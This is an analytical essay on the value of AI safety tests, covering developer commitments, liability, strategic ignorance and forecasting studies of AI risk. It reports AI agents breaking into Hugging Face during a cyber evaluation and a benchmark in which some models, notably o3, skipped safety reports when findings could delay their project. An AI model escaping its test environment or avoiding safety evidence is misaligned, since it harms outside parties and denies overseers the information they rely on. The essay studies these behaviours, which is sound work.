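OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 at its own discretion. Many developers have also promised in advance to take certain steps if a test shows a dangerous capability. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that the idea is for a company to name the capabilities it isn't yet prepared to handle and the safeguards each would require. If a model reaches one of these capabilities before its safeguards are ready, the company halts further development until they are.

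Such a promise adds nothing to the value of a test if the developer's aims never change, because the developer would choose the best action after each result anyway. The promise matters when the developer's interests at the time of the decision differ from those of the people it protects, or from the developer's own earlier judgement.

Suppose that holding a model costs society 1 unit, as in the running example, but costs the company 4 because customers would move to a competitor. The company's break-even probability is then 40% instead of 10%. A flag raises the probability of danger to only 30%, so the company will release the model whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to the public. If the company promises to hold any flagged model and keeps that promise, the test is worth 0.265 units to the public. But keeping the promise makes the company worse off by 0.14 units on average,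 so it has a reason to break the promise when a model is flagged.

Painter, who leads METR's policy work, adds that a commitment can be useful before anyone runs a test. Managers may see security and safety work as secondary to building better models. If a lack of safeguards could delay the next model, they have a reason to hire people for that work and start it earlier. But the security requirements can be a heavy burden for small firms. One person told Painter that meeting them might take a company's entire staff of 30 away from research.

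Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause, which the company dropped when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One argument for dropping such a pledge is that if competitors already offer equally dangerous models, holding one back delays its benefits without preventing the harm. METR's original proposal for these policies included an escape clause for this situation. A company could continue if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, but it would have to tell the authorities, argue for government intervention and be open with the public about how serious the danger was.

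The objection is that the company itself would judge when the exception applied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model, in which case holding this one back prevents no harm. Counting society's costs, an unconditional promise to hold flagged models is worth 0.265 units if there is no such competitor and loses 0.135 if there is, for an average of 0.065. If the promise has an escape clause for that case and the company uses it honestly, the promise is worth about 0.13, twice as much. But if the company also invokes the clause in half of the cases where it shouldn't, the value falls back to about 0.066. The case for an escape clause therefore depends on whether anyone can check how the company uses it.

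A company may still pause after dropping its pledge to do so. Anthropic paused general releases of its advanced models in November 2026, nine months after removing its pledge. A pause can do as much good without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on it when they estimate what a test is worth.

Painter also expected tests to become less useful as conditions for action, because it was getting harder to design tasks that models would fail. He suggested basing some commitments on other evidence, such as incident reports. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI paused some of its training because of an incident during a test, the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than a test score.

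### Choosing the decision before designing the test

A developer can avoid some wasted testing by asking at the start what the result is for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they develop it. It advises them next to describe how harm could occur, identify the abilities that would make the biggest difference, and set the level at which each becomes dangerous.

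In one example, an official is deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about software developers who already work at these sites. Because these developers can already program and already have inside knowledge, it isn't worth testing the system's general programming skill or its ability to research a target from outside. The ability to move from one computer to another inside the network matters much more. One possible threshold is that the system can write code that spreads this way and causes damage in 10% of attempts against the security products the sites actually use.

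The decision also affects how to score the test. A model that completes most of an attack but fails at the last step scores zero on an all-or-nothing test. That may be appropriate if the official is worried about models acting alone. If the official is worried about a model helping a skilled person, success on the separate steps is more informative, because the person could complete the last step. Choosing the scoring method after the test can lead to disputes like the one over METR's readings of GPT-5.6 Sol.

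Gekker and colleagues want people to agree on thresholds while designing the test, and to make them clear enough that experts can later agree on whether a model has crossed them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's testers at UK AISI, describes a similar long-term goal of defining in advance which results would count as above each threshold. OpenAI's three tests for GPT-5.3-Codex come close to this standard. Its bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, as Jain described it, was looser, though it led to more drastic action.

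This advice comes from the experience of people who build evaluations, and Gekker and colleagues note that it still needs experimental testing. It leaves out the default action and the prior. The biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex were run for a known decision and had expert scores for comparison, but the safeguards were going to stay on whatever the results. Before paying for a test, a developer should also write down what it will do if the result is good or bad.

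## Can a free test do harm, or be unwelcome?

The theorem that a free test can't have a negative value depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail. These are that the person deciding reads the result correctly, that running the test changes nothing else, and that nobody else reacts in a way that affects the outcome. The theorem also counts only the decider's payoffs and assumes that they don't depend on what the decider knows.

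The simplest way a free test can do harm is by causing damage while it runs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, running the test caused the harm, regardless of what OpenAI then did with the result.

### Misreading a result

People often confuse a test's sensitivity with the probability that a flagged case is real. The test in the running example flags 80% of unsafe models, so a careless developer might take a flag to mean an 80% chance of danger. With a prior of 5%, the correct figure is 30%. The mistake is harmless in this example because the developer should hold the model whether the chance is 30% or 80%.

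With a prior of 1%, however, the developer should release even a flagged model. Out of 1,000 models, the careless developer would hold 8 unsafe ones, saving 72 units, and 99 safe ones, wasting 99. The free test makes this developer worse off by 0.027 units per model.

Taking a clear result as proof of safety can do more damage. If the prior chance that a model is unsafe is 40%, the default is to hold it, and a cleared model still has a 13% chance of being unsafe. For every 1,000 models tested, a developer who releases all the cleared ones gains 540 units from the safe models and loses 720 on the unsafe ones, so using the test this way is worse than holding every model by 0.18 units per model. Working out the right action for each result before the test would prevent both errors.

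### When other people learn the result

The theorem applies to one person whose results don't depend on what other people do. When people trade, the value of information depends on who else has it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagines a community in which everyone owns the same claims to corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have either 200 units next year (probability 60%) or 80 units (probability 40%). People can trade claims to next year's corn in either case, but they can't store corn or grow more.

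Suppose one person secretly learns whether next year's harvest will be good or bad. If the harvest will be good, he can sell his claims to corn in a bad year, which he knows are worthless, and buy more claims to corn in a good year. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The prospect of learning the answer raises his expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210, about as much as doubling next year's corn in both cases would.

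If everybody learns the answer, the price of the worthless claims immediately falls to zero, so nobody can profit from selling them. Everyone consumes the same amount of corn as before, and expected utility stays at 9.537. If only one person learns it, the information is worth a lot to him but has no social value, because his whole gain comes from the people he trades with.

Public information can even make everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers have fields that suit different weather. In a wet year the first harvests 160 units and the second 40, and in a dry year these amounts are reversed. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the farmers can agree to share their harvests equally, which guarantees each of them 100 units.

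Suppose a perfect forecast comes out before they sign. The farmer who is about to do well no longer has a reason to share, so each farmer faces an even chance of 160 or 40. With the same kind of utility function as in Hirshleifer's example, that gamble is only as good as 80 units for certain, so each farmer would pay up to 20 units to stop the free forecast. A farmer could ignore the forecast but can't make the other ignore it, so they lose the option to share.

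If the farmers sign the insurance agreement before the forecast comes out, the forecast does no harm. If it comes out first but they can use it to plant better crops, the gain may make up for the lost insurance, though in this example harvests would have to be a quarter larger. Hirshleifer similarly concludes that public information has social value when it improves production, but that people may have to weigh this against the added risk to their own wealth.

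A safety test is mostly of the productive kind, because holding back an unsafe model prevents harm instead of moving money around. But a test can also remove the chance to insure, so a developer that wants cover against claims for damages might reasonably prefer to buy the policy before an insurer can see the result.

People can also want too much information. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced their own horse will win and expect to make $90 betting on it, they will split the cost of the race. They can't all be right, and society loses $95 on the race.

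### Advice that stops a better investigation

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) describes a different way for free information to do harm. In the paper's model, someone receives correct advice from an AI system, decides how much more to find out at a cost, and then acts. The person uses the advice rationally.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is one of three kinds:

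| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating always yields 0. The doctor can run further tests, whose cost rises with how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. Without the AI system, the doctor tests a fair amount. The decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the testing costs 0.244, which leaves a net value of 0.120.

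The AI system identifies only whether the patient's condition is severe, and it is always right. If the condition is severe, the doctor treats the patient, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. If it isn't, the patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being harmed by treatment. Further testing is then no longer worth its cost to the doctor, who sends the patient home untreated.

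| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value of the decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of further tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The advice more than doubles the net value but reduces the quality of the decisions by 17.6%. Low-risk patients are worse off because they all now go untreated, whereas the doctor's own tests would have identified some of them.

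Whether this is harm depends on whose interests count. If the burden of testing matters to society just as the benefit of treatment does, the advice is an improvement. If the burden is mostly the doctor's effort and the patients care only about being treated correctly, the advice leaves the patients worse off. A hospital would miss the problem if it measured only the doctor's workload or only the accuracy of the advice.

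With entropy costs, free advice never lowers the net value, so the theorem still holds for the doctor. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different cost formula in which both the gross and the net value fall. This can happen only if the same follow-up tests cost more, on average, after the advice than before it. The advice then changes the cost of the doctor's options, and the theorem assumes that a test doesn't do this.

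Better advice doesn't always improve decisions. If the AI system gave its advice to a growing share of patients, the quality of decisions would fall steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. It would recover only as the system began to reveal the exact condition, rising to 0.600. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse, because people then rely on it more and investigate less.

Chen and colleagues prove that a loss of gross value is impossible when there are only two states, so it can't occur in the running example. But real models can be unsafe in several ways. A quick test that rules out the worst danger might persuade a developer to skip a longer investigation that would have found a lesser one. The 17.6% comes from payoffs that Chen and colleagues chose for their example, so it shows that such losses are possible but not how common they are. They advise recording how much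 follow-up testing people do after getting AI advice, as well as what they finally decide.

### A developer that bears a tenth of the harm

Private and social value also differ when one party makes the decision and others suffer the consequences. Suppose the developer in the running example bears only a tenth of the loss from releasing an unsafe model, perhaps through lost customers and lawsuits, and the public bears the rest.

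The developer now loses 1 unit whether it releases an unsafe model or holds it, so it gains nothing by holding even a model it knows to be unsafe. No test of the model can therefore be worth anything to the developer. For society, acting on the usual test is still worth 0.265 units. If the test costs 0.1 units, society should want the developer to run it, but the developer can rationally decline.

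Liability would change this by making the developer pay for more of the harm. If the developer bears a share λ of the harm, the free test is worth

0.4λ − 0.135

to it, or nothing if that is negative. The first term is the harm it avoids paying for on the unsafe models it holds, and the second is the cost of holding every flagged model. The test has no value to the developer until its share reaches about 34%. If the test costs 0.1, the share has to reach 59%. Raising it from a tenth to a quarter would therefore accomplish nothing in this example, apart from making the developer pay more when something goes wrong. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

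A duty to publish test results works differently. Suppose the developer loses 1 unit in sales if it releases a model that the public knows was flagged. Releasing after a flag then costs it about 1.3 on average, so it will hold the model. If testing is optional, the developer will foresee this and skip the free test. Running it would make the developer worse off by 0.095, because it would have to hold 95 safe models out of every 1,000 and would gain nothing itself from holding the unsafe ones.

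The table compares these arrangements for a free test. The gains are relative to having no test under the same rule.

| Arrangement | Developer's choice | Gain to the developer | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears a tenth of the harm | Releases whatever the result | 0 | 0 |
| Bears half of the harm | Tests and holds flagged models | 0.065 | 0.265 |
| Bears all of the harm | Tests and holds flagged models | 0.265 | 0.265 |
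| Must publish results, but testing is optional | Doesn't test | 0 | 0 |
| Must test and publish results | Holds flagged models | −0.095 | 0.265 |
| Outsiders test and tell only the developer | Releases whatever the result | 0 | 0 |

A clean result might also attract customers. If each clean result brought in at least 0.11 units of extra business, the developer would test voluntarily even with a duty to publish. Customers who know a test is available may become suspicious of a developer that doesn't run it, which would have a similar effect.

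Outside testing means the developer no longer chooses whether to test, and it can also end the developer's influence over how carefully the test is done. But the public gains nothing if the developer alone sees the result and still decides what to do, so the outside tester needs the power to publish the result or stop the release.

That power creates another conflict of interest. An official who gets blamed for every disaster but never for needless delays may hold back every model. In the running example, society would then lose 1 unit per model, twice what it would lose if every model were released without a test.

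### Choosing not to know

A rule that punishes only people who knew about a danger has the same weakness as a duty to publish. Suppose a developer pays for a tenth of the harm if it never tested the model, but for all of it if it released a model that a test had flagged. The developer would then hold back flagged models, but the free test would again be worth −0.095 to it. Avoiding information to escape the consequences of having it is called strategic ignorance.

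People do this even when no law is involved. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked each player to choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A gave the player $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. When players could see these amounts, 74% chose option B.

In another version, players saw only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped between the two options. If they were swapped, option A was better for both people. Players could find out by clicking a button, at no charge, but about half didn't. In the games where the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% now chose the fair option, and everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6.

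For a completely selfish player, the missing information has no value, because option A pays more either way. Now suppose another player would be fair if she knew the facts, because knowingly taking the selfish option would feel as bad to her as losing $2. If she looks, she will get $5 when interests conflict and $6 when they don't, an average of $5.50. If she doesn't look, she can take $6 with a clear conscience. The free information is therefore worth −50 cents to her. Her payoff depends on what she knows when she chooses, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

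Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. One objection is that people might have skipped clicking because it takes effort and delays payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by having players open one of two folders, only one of which showed the stranger's payments. They also made the choices anonymous even to the experimenters. The proportion of fair choices still fell, from 78% to 22%, although only 27 people made a choice.

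Later experiments support the basic finding but suggest a smaller effect. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions in *Ignorance by choice* and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour fell by about 16 percentage points.

The motive is less certain. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original study didn't separate guilt from worry about one's reputation or from a belief that the norms are different when the facts are hidden. A person might also have an innocent reason for not looking, such as being short of time. These experiments involve individuals and a few dollars, so they are weak evidence about companies. But the financial reasons in the previous example are enough for a company to avoid a test, even without guilt.

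### Whether AI models look before they act

As AI models take on more work, they may have to decide whether to check for a problem before going ahead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) introduced a benchmark called SAFE to measure whether they check. The model plays a professional, such as a clinical director, who is about to launch an AI system. It can inspect a safety report first or launch at once. If it inspects the report, it can then halt, launch, or launch with a partial fix.

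SAFE's 900 environments combine five fields of work with different probabilities of a problem, levels of severity, costs of inspection and ways of presenting the evidence. Each of the four models went through every environment five times. The rates below are for environments that offered a named report, except in the last column, which comes from a separate set of 50 scenarios. Tafveez chose some of those because models had often skipped inspection in them, so cost matters less in general than that column suggests.

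| Model | Inspection rate | From negligible to high severity | From 10% to 70% probability | From free to a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout | 100% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |

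The models responded strongly to severity and cost but much less to probability, which changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. The benchmark specifies its payoffs, so we can calculate how much probability should have mattered. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns 0.

Suppose that the launch fails if the system has any problem and succeeds otherwise, and that the report is accurate. Let *p* be the probability of a problem. Skipping the report yields 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* on average. Inspecting and halting if there is a problem yields 100(1 − *p*), so inspection is worth 150*p*.

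| Probability of a problem | Value of inspecting | Numerical costs at which it is worthwhile | Value if the model could also cancel without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 0 and 10 | 15 |
| 40% | 60 | 0, 10 and 30 (60 is break-even) | 60 |
| 70% | 105 | 0, 10, 30 and 60 | 30 |

On these assumptions, a model that maximised its points would inspect at half of the numerical cost levels when the probability was 10% and at all of them when it was 70%. That rise of 50 percentage points is more than twice the largest rise observed. The comparison is rough because Tafveez's rates may also include a fifth cost condition, in which asking for the report could get the project cancelled.

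The last column of the table shows that much of the value at 70% comes from a restriction in the benchmark. A model that skips the report has to launch, even though launching at 70% loses 75 points on average. If it could cancel without inspecting, inspection would be worth most at 40%, where launching and cancelling are equally good. o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, which would make sense if the benchmark let it cancel without inspecting.

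The assumption that every problem causes a failure matters even more. The loss is 150 points whatever the severity, so on the stated payoffs alone, severity shouldn't affect the choice. But the benchmark describes a negligible problem as a documentation error that affects nobody, and a sensible reader wouldn't expect that to ruin a launch. If a problem causes a failure with probability *f*, inspection is worth *p* × (250*f* − 100) when *f* is above 40% and nothing otherwise. Responding strongly to severity could therefore reflect a reasonable inference about *f*.

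This also weakens the evidence that the models neglect probability. If only medium and high-severity problems cause failures, the ideal rise in inspection between 10% and 70% falls from 50 percentage points to 25. Sonnet's rise of 21 is close to that, though o3's 13 and GPT-5.5's 14 are still low. A version of SAFE that included the probability of each kind of problem causing a failure would be a clearer test of whether the models neglect probability.

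Tafveez also tested for strategic ignorance by telling models that they would have to fix any problem they found. All four models always inspected when inspection was free and they had no such duty. Adding a duty that might delay or cancel the project reduced o3's inspection rate to 40% and Sonnet's to 90%, and had no effect on the other two. When the duty remained but the prompt didn't mention delay or cancellation, the rates rose to 86% and 96%. o3 therefore seems to have avoided inspection mainly because fixing a problem might delay or cancel the project, much like the developer that declines a test because it would have to publish the result.

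None of the models' explanations for skipping the report was that it was better not to know. Nearly all of them compared costs and benefits, though the scoring rules favoured labelling them that way. Explanations are also an unreliable guide to what determines a model's choice. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem to 70% in cases that Sonnet had skipped, Sonnet mentioned the increase at least 92% of the time but changed its decision only 30% of the time.

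A model can also inspect often and still be less cautious about what it finds. Opus inspected most often but halted least often after inspecting, in 53% of cases compared with 74% for Sonnet. Opus still halted every time the finding was serious enough to require it, so its rate is lower mostly because it was willing to go ahead after minor findings.

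## Can forecasters estimate the value of a test well enough to use it?

To value a test before running it, someone has to forecast five things:

- the prior probability that the model is unsafe
- how likely each result is
- how likely the model is to be unsafe after each result
- the payoff from each action if the model is safe and if it is unsafe
- whether the people in charge will act on the result

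The last one, the chance that managers will act on the result, is easy to leave out. In the running example, the test is worth 0.265 units if managers are certain to hold every flagged model, and half as much if there is only an even chance that they will.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The first three forecasts constrain one another. The chances of danger after each result, weighted by how likely the results are, must average to the prior chance of danger. People who make the forecasts one at a time can easily break this rule.

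Suppose an adviser puts the prior probability of danger at 5%, the chance of a flag at 25%, the chance of danger after a flag at 40%, and the chance of danger after a clear result at 2%. Each figure sounds reasonable, but the last three imply a prior of 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 2% = 11.5%. With the usual payoffs, they also make the test worth 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.75 units, more than the 0.45 units that perfect information would be worth at a prior of 5%.

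The adviser has to change something, and the value of the test depends on what:

| Forecast the adviser revises | New figure | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 11.5% | 0.60 |
| Chance of a flag | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| Danger after a flag | 14% | 0.10 |

Changing the estimated risk after a clear result can't make the forecasts consistent, because they already imply that 10% of all models are both flagged and unsafe, twice the 5% prior probability that a model is unsafe.

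A simple safeguard is to ask the forecaster for only three of the four figures and calculate the fourth. If it comes out below 0% or above 100%, the forecaster needs to reconsider the other three.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would be most informative about the risk from AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Each participant first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The participants then named, usually for three successive dates, events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot.

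The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered shorter surveys. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was about 17%.

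To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a score that they call "value of information". It measures how far a forecaster expects an answer to move their belief, using a standard measure of the distance between probabilities called Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an event *c* and an outcome *U*, the score is

P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

where D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)]. They then divide this by the score for learning the outcome itself, so a question that settled the matter completely would get 100%. This is Lindley's measure of information applied to a single question.

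For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The question being valued was whether, by 2030, AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, moving freely or using their money. The forecaster thought this only 0.5% likely, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The formula gives this question 25% of the maximum.

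The table shows average scores for some of the questions.

| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of finance, voting or other basic activities | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible at fairly low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
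| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI system passes a particular Turing test (from a forecasting platform) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The main comparison was between the questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

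The interviews were likely to do better because they were designed to find informative questions, while people on the platforms choose questions for many reasons. The researchers had also filtered their questions, partly by using earlier answers from the same superforecasters. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is.

The study is much weaker evidence about which individual questions are best. No difference between two questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 3.55% for the first question in the table came mostly from one superforecaster's score of 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The filtering was also unreliable, because it removed a question about AI systems killing more than a million people, which the researchers later restored and which then got the highest score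 from the superforecasters.

### A change of belief is not a gain

Like Lindley's measure, the institute's score ignores actions and payoffs, so it can rank questions differently from their value to a decision.

Suppose the developer in the running example, whose prior probability of danger is 5%, can learn the answer to one of two questions. The first answer would move that probability to either 9.5% or 0.5%, with equal chances. The second has a 2% chance of raising it to 30%, and would otherwise lower it to about 4.5%.

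| | Institute's score | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 13% of the maximum | 0 |
| Second question | 3.4% of the maximum | 0.04 |

The first question scores almost four times as high, but either answer to it would leave the probability of danger below the 10% break-even point, so the developer would release the model anyway. The developer will probably learn very little from the second question, but its answer might stop the release.

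The score also works less well for events that people respond to. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why the experts thought a harmful incident would make extinction more likely, since it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only a few experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect much of a reaction to this kind of incident. In another of its studies, worried participants said that escalating incidents with many deaths or heavy damage would lower their estimates, mostly because of the likely reaction.

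Suppose that the risk after a warning would be 20% if people ignored it and 4% if they responded, and that a forecaster expects a response with 75% probability. Her estimate after the warning is then 8%. If it was also 8% before, the question scores zero, although the warning would probably prompt a response that cuts the risk by 16 percentage points. A single estimate of the danger after a result includes the forecaster's guess about the response, so to value a test, forecasters need to estimate the danger separately for each possible action.

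### The question about METR

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI. They brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing the subject and looking for questions, most of them resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

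One of the strongest questions was whether a safety test by METR or a similar group would show, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said they would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

Even so, the expected effect was small. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

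There is a mathematical reason not to expect much more. If two people agree on how likely such a finding is, and the more concerned person's estimate of the risk will stay higher whatever happens, the expected gap between their estimates cannot shrink. Suppose the concerned person puts the risk at 20%, and would move to 26% after the finding and 14% without it. A sceptic puts it at 1%, and would move to 1.8% or 0.2%. If both think the finding is 50% likely, the gap will be either 24.2 or 13.8 percentage points, an average of 19, the same as now.

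Now suppose the sceptic thinks the finding is only 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5% depending on the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's method uses a compromise between the two sides' probabilities for the finding, which is 25% here. The expected gap then falls to about 15 points. The institute also argues that if one question could settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

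Closing the gap might not matter for policy. One participant in the sceptical group argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative question, a concerned person starts at 25% and would move to either 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on the answer. If any risk above 1% calls for the same response, neither answer would change what that person wants done.

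The METR question can stay open until 2030, though a positive finding could settle it earlier. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 did not settle it. Its main conclusions were about automated AI research, and a model might be able to survive on its own without being able to automate that research. In the break-in at Hugging Face that July, AI agents attacked computers outside their test, which is only part of what the question covers.

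People may also disagree about what would count as the event they are forecasting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown means. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies, so that new copies start up when one is switched off, or breaking into secure private data centres, which is much harder. Two forecasters who read the question differently might give different probabilities even if they agree about what AI systems will be able to do.

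### How accurate the forecasts are

Nobody can yet check whether the forecasts in these two studies were accurate. The extinction forecasts run to 2100, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers events less than two years away. Researchers also know little about how accurately people forecast one event on the assumption that another happens. McCaslin and colleagues found that the superforecasters often gave impossible combinations of probabilities at first, rating extinction as less likely overall than extinction together with the event in question.

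The priors weren't stable either. Seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey in early 2024, and their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% for the full group of eight in July 2023. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. The researchers suggest that events in between, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have had an effect.

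Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, four of the study's most informative questions, and extinction conditional on each of the four. This could show whether a larger group agrees with the superforecasters, but it can't show whether the conditional forecasts are right, because each event will either happen or not, and nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise.

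Forecasts of test results are easier to check. Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) asked about a single evaluation by METR, then part of the organisation ARC. Its 106 forecasters put the chance at 1.8%. One forecast like this is almost no evidence of accuracy, since an event with a 10% chance would also usually not happen. But the difference matters for the value of a test. If stopping a dangerous model would gain 100 units, a 1.8% chance of discovering the danger is worth 1.8 units and a 10% chance is worth 10.

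Some evidence suggests that forecasters expect too little progress in AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This is a second-hand summary, and looking only at events that happened makes any forecaster seem too cautious. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

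Forecasts of faster progress have not yet resolved. In a pilot study METR (2025) published with the institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI research would progress three times as fast by 2029. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. That threshold is lower and uses a different measure, but it was met more than two years before the forecast's deadline, so 8% looks low to me.

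### How an underestimate misprices a test

Suppose a test gives a high or a low score. A model with a high score has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and a model with a low score has a 1% chance. The payoffs are the same as in the running example. A developer relies on forecasters who think a high score is 9.7% likely, so it plans to release the model and values the test at 0.097 × 2 = 0.19 units.

The table shows what the test would be worth if a high score were more likely than the forecasters estimated. The third column gives its value to a developer who knows the correct probability, and the last column gives its value to a developer who believes the forecasters and would release the model if it didn't run the test.

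| Chance of a high score | Prior this implies | Value with the right forecast | Gain if the developer would otherwise release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 3.8% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 31% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 15.5% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.09 | 1.80 |

If a high score is 50% likely, a well-informed developer would hold the model by default, and the test would be valuable because a low score would allow a release. The test is worth more to a misinformed developer, who would wrongly release the model by default, because a high score would correct the mistake. This developer would gain 1.00 units from the test but would value it at no more than 0.19 units.

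At 90%, a well-informed developer would hardly need the test, while the misinformed one would gain 1.80 units. So developers who underestimate AI progress will tend to undervalue the tests that could show them they are wrong. The gain assumes that they read the score correctly, since a developer who dismissed a high score as a fluke would gain nothing.

### Uncertain inputs in health economics

Health economists rarely know their inputs exactly either, so they usually assign probabilities to a range of possible values for each one. A computer then draws a value for every input, works out the payoff of each treatment, and repeats this thousands of times. The treatment with the best average payoff is the best choice for now. The value of perfect information is the average gain from choosing the best treatment separately in each run instead of using that one throughout.

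This shows how much depends on the uncertain inputs, but it can't correct a range that is in the wrong place, which was the problem with the model of intravenous fluids for children with malaria.

The method is also useful when advisers disagree. Suppose one adviser puts the probability that a model is unsafe at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Each is sure enough of the right action to ignore the result of the usual test, so both would value the test at zero and advise against running it. But a developer who trusts them equally has a prior of 20.5%, at which the test is worth 0.35 units. The developer should therefore average the advisers' probabilities and then value the test, rather than average their valuations.

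McCaslin and colleagues scored each question for each person and then averaged the scores. This is a reasonable way to find out what would change the minds of a group's members, but it doesn't show how useful a question's answer would be to a policymaker who has listened to all of them and isn't sure whom to believe.

It is less clear whether health economists' estimates have changed which studies get funded. The analyses of malaria treatment and air pollution show how the method works, but they don't report that a funder used it and chose a different study as a result. As with OpenAI's safety tests, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. A funder could find out by ranking proposals before and after seeing the estimates, then publishing both lists.

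### How precise the forecasts need to be

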